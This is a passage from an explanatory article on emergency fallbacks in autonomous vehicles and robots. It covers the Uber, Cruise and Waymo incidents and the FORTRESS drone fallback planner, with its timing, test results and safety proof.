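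The delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In any emergency that needed hard braking, the software therefore waited one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began. She had looked down about six seconds before the crash and kept looking down for five seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

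After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's maximum, as soon as it recognised the emergency would have reduced the speed at which the car hit the woman from 39 miles per hour to about 17. But Uber also limited how abruptly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35.

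The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

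Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false alarms, but only while its recovery can still succeed. Uber's delay began when the car could no longer steer around the woman, and during the delay her safety depended on an operator who wasn't watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking would only reduce the impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking available.

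### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. This manoeuvre dragged her about 20 feet, according to Cruise's summary of the investigation it commissioned. She survived with severe injuries.

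The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi continued instead of making an emergency stop because its software was wrong about the pedestrian's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

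Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, because it clears the lane for other traffic. But even if engineers had verified that the car would steer smoothly to the kerb and stop, the woman would still have been under it. The F-16 has only one preset manoeuvre, but a machine with several has to choose among them, and that choice requires an understanding of what has happened.

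A rule to stay still after any collision with a person would also have needed software that recognised the person. A rule to stay still after any collision would avoid that requirement, but it would leave cars blocking the road even after minor scrapes.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should cross, and waits at the junction until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment.

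The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops in which a car waited at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. People had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

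In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire engines going to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city says its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff probably left many incidents unreported.

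Asking a person works well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need it at once. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so they handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, there is almost no wait. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

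Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a junction could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued that the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

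Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. These changes address power cuts in particular. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

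Programming the cars to cross dark junctions without asking is also risky, because the four-way-stop rule is wrong when a police officer is directing traffic, as happened at some junctions during the power cut. On 20 November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars partly because they had trouble at manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

### Preparing a fallback in advance

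The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the Waymo cars should have moved. A fixed rule to halt or to clear the road would have been wrong in one of the two cases. Ganai and colleagues designed FORTRESS, the system with the fast, embedding-based danger check, to choose a fallback that suits the scene. It does most of the slow reasoning beforehand:

1. Engineers write general strategies, such as "land on an empty flat roof".
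2. While the drone flies normally, a VLM marks suitable places in the camera image. Software uses depth data to convert them into 3D coordinates and stores them.
3. A large model lists the area's dangers, and FORTRESS sets the thresholds for the danger check.
4. When a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm, a conventional planner looks for a path to one of the stored places.
5. If it finds no safe path, it tries another place or another strategy. It can also record which dangers ruled out each option.

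The planner judges a path by its worst moment. Ganai and colleagues write the ideal path as

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \max_{h}\; \max_{x \in \tau}\; \theta_h(x),$$

where $\tau$ is a path that the drone can fly to the chosen place, $x$ is a point on it, and $\theta_h(x)$ is positive if the point is too close to danger $h$. The dangers include ordinary collisions. A path is acceptable only if its highest score is zero or less, so a long safe stretch can't compensate for one point beside a fire. In practice the planner finds an approximate solution by building a path in short steps and discarding unsafe points.

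The VLM sometimes marks bad landing places, such as ones near people or cars. In the test on a real drone, FORTRESS therefore also checked each place for danger, with an extra half-metre of clearance, before accepting it.

### How fast and how safe it was

Ganai and colleagues measured each part on the real drone:

| Task | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before an alarm | 5.8 seconds |
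| List dangers | Before an alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before an alarm | 3.9 or 5.4 seconds, depending on the model |
| Check for danger | After an alarm | 0.011 seconds |
| Plan a path | After an alarm | 1.28 seconds |

Doing everything after the alarm would take at least 14 seconds. The preparation cuts that to about 1.3 seconds, which is short enough for a drone that can hover while it waits. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 26 metres in that time, so it would need to take some other action first.

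The researchers tested FORTRESS in a simulated city where some roofs had people, fire engines, traffic cones or cars on them. It produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time, and its failures happened because every roof had something dangerous on it. The researchers compared it with adapted versions of two earlier methods, giving both the same landing-place finder and path planner. One avoided only collisions and planned routes close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. The other stayed 4 metres from every object, dangerous or not, and often found no route.

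The researchers tested the real drone over a model city in which one roof was on fire, one was a building site and one was a car park. Two others were safe, and the drone landed on one of them, a roof garden. The test shows that the parts work together, but it gives no failure rate. The drone also got its position from an external motion-capture system, whereas over a real city it would have to work out its position itself.

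The researchers prove that the drone keeps its distance from the dangers it has marked. Suppose it must stay a distance $l$ from a danger and may drift up to $\eta$ from its planned path. The planner keeps every waypoint at least $l + \eta'$ away, with $\eta'$ larger than $\eta$. A straight line between two waypoints can pass closer to the danger than either of them, so neighbouring waypoints must be less than

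$$2\sqrt{(\eta'-\eta)^2 + 2(l+\eta)(\eta'-\eta)}$$

apart. If $l$ is 1.5 metres, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\eta'$ is 0.2, the limit is about 1.15 metres. A further condition ensures that the drone doesn't overshoot its landing area.

Like RoboGuard's theorem, this proof assumes the dangers have been marked correctly. The danger check missed some hazards in the tests on the four-legged robot. If it misses a person on a roof, the drone can follow the proved path to that person.

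### A verified action or a suitable one

A fixed fallback has better evidence behind it because engineers can simulate and test one manoeuvre thousands of times, as the F-16's developers did. It may also need only a few sensors, whereas FORTRESS needs cameras, an object detector and several learned models. If the monitor rejected the plan because the camera had failed, FORTRESS could fail for the same reason, but a command to brake would still work.

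Even thorough testing of a manoeuvre shows only that the machine can perform it, not that it suits the scene. Braking is usually right for a warehouse robot with a clear floor around it, but it causes harm when a car brakes in a lane that a fire engine needs. This failure can be hard to foresee because the braking itself works correctly.

The value of a reasoned fallback therefore depends on how often stopping is dangerous. A home robot putting away books can simply stop, so using a large model to choose a fallback would introduce new errors for little benefit. A drone over a crowd has to land somewhere, and any preset landing site may have people on it.

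Black-box Simplex handles part of the trust problem by having a simple program check the escape that an untrusted planner proposes. The program can confirm that a drone will reach a roof without hitting anything, but it can't rule out people on the roof whom the perception software has missed. Judging whether a landing would endanger people is what made a reasoned fallback attractive, and it is also the hardest part of the decision to check.

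FORTRESS still relies on engineers to write the strategies, its destinations can't move, and its clearances don't adapt to wind or slippery ground. It aims to prevent failures, and Ganai and colleagues leave recovery from one already under way, such as a collision, to future work, so the Cruise car's situation would fall outside its design. When every roof is occupied, the planner returns no path, so the drone still needs a fixed fallback action, such as hovering until its battery runs low.
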